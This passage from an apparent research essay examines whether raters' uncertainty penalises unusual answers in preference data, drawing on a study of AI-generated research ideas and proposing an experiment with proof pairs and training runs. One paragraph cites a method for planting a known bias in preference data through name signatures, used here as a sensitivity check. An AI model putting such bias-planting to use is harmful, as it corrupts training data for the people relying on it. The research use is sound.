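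One reason for the fall is that proposals can promise work that is never done. Six of the model's ideas included an evaluation by human judges, but the people carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions. Si and colleagues think the more important reason is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of a paper could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and other flaws.

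The fall in novelty is odd, because the people who carried out the ideas weren't allowed to change the main method. Reading a full paper may have shown reviewers how close the idea was to existing work. Disappointing results may also have led them to lower all their scores, as could have happened to the running shoe in 2012. Disappointing results can't fully explain the fall, though, since the overall score for human ideas fell by 0.63 while their novelty score stayed the same. Only some people reviewed both proposals and papers, so part of the change in any score may come from the change of reviewers.

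Of the studies here, this one also comes closest to testing peers as forecasters, since the reviewers did the same kind of research themselves. They forecast poorly. Scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases, and the model's more exciting proposals tended, if anything, to become less exciting papers. But the study had no supervisors or lay people to compare them with. Peers could still be better forecasters than those groups, as the performers may have been in Berg's circus study. The study also can't show whether people without expertise would judge an unusual but correct answer more or less harshly.

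The remaining prediction, that raters may favour unusual answers already shown to work, has to be tested on ideas that succeeded. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers saw the results of every project, good or bad. Si and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check whether scores rose for the model's ideas whose experiments turned out well. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so a rise might not carry over to other subjects.

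The result for proposals is more worrying for developers because a rater who compares two business plans, like the reviewers who saw only a proposal, judges the plans before anyone has tried them. She also usually has less time and expertise than those reviewers. If she is impressed by ambitious plans that would fail in practice, training will make such plans more common.

### An experiment to test the transfer

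To test whether uncertainty makes raters mark down unusual answers, and whether a model then learns to avoid them, researchers need answers whose quality they already know, such as short proofs and computer programs. For example, they could pair Euclid's familiar proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers with a less well-known one that uses Fermat numbers. Both are correct, and an editor could make them equally long and clear. The researchers should measure how unusual each answer is both by its probability under a base model and by asking a separate group of people whether they have seen the approach before.

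Raters would choose the better answer in each pair. Half would learn that a lottery decides part of their pay, as in the 2012 experiment, and the others would know their exact pay. A separately chosen half would see a note that an expert or an automatic test had confirmed both answers. Combining these conditions would help separate three reasons for marking down the unusual answer.

| Reason for the deduction | Effect of the lottery | Effect of seeing the check |
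|---|---|---|
| Raters doubt that the unusual answer is correct | Little or none | Deduction shrinks |
| General uncertainty turns people against novelty | Deduction grows | Little or none |
| Raters prefer the kind of text they are used to | Little or none | Little or none |

Some pairs should consist of two ordinary answers of different quality, to show whether the lottery just makes people careless. Other pairs should contain an unusual answer that is wrong, and should not be described as checked. Without these pairs, a rater who liked every unusual answer would look like a good judge. Including both specialists and lay people would show whether being able to check an answer oneself has the same effect as the note.

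The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose raters with fixed pay choose the unusual answer 45 per cent of the time and raters in the lottery choose it 40 per cent of the time. If each person judges 40 such pairs, and individual raters' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 270 raters in total would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the lottery matters less to people who have seen the check would take several times as many raters.

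The researchers would then train two copies of the same model, one on the choices of each group, and count unusual answers to new prompts. If the starting model gives an unusual answer 10 per cent of the time, the formula from the previous section predicts these shares after training:

| β | Trained on raters with fixed pay | Trained on raters in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

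A third model would help to interpret a null result. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a way to plant a bias of known size in preference data, by ending each answer with a signature whose first name suggests the writer's gender and race. Researchers could similarly switch a known number of the fixed-pay raters' choices from the unusual answer to the ordinary one. If a model trained on the altered data gave no fewer unusual answers, the training method would be too insensitive to detect an effect of the lottery. Researchers should also repeat each training run with several random seeds, since a gap as small as 1.4 points could easily arise between two runs on identical data.
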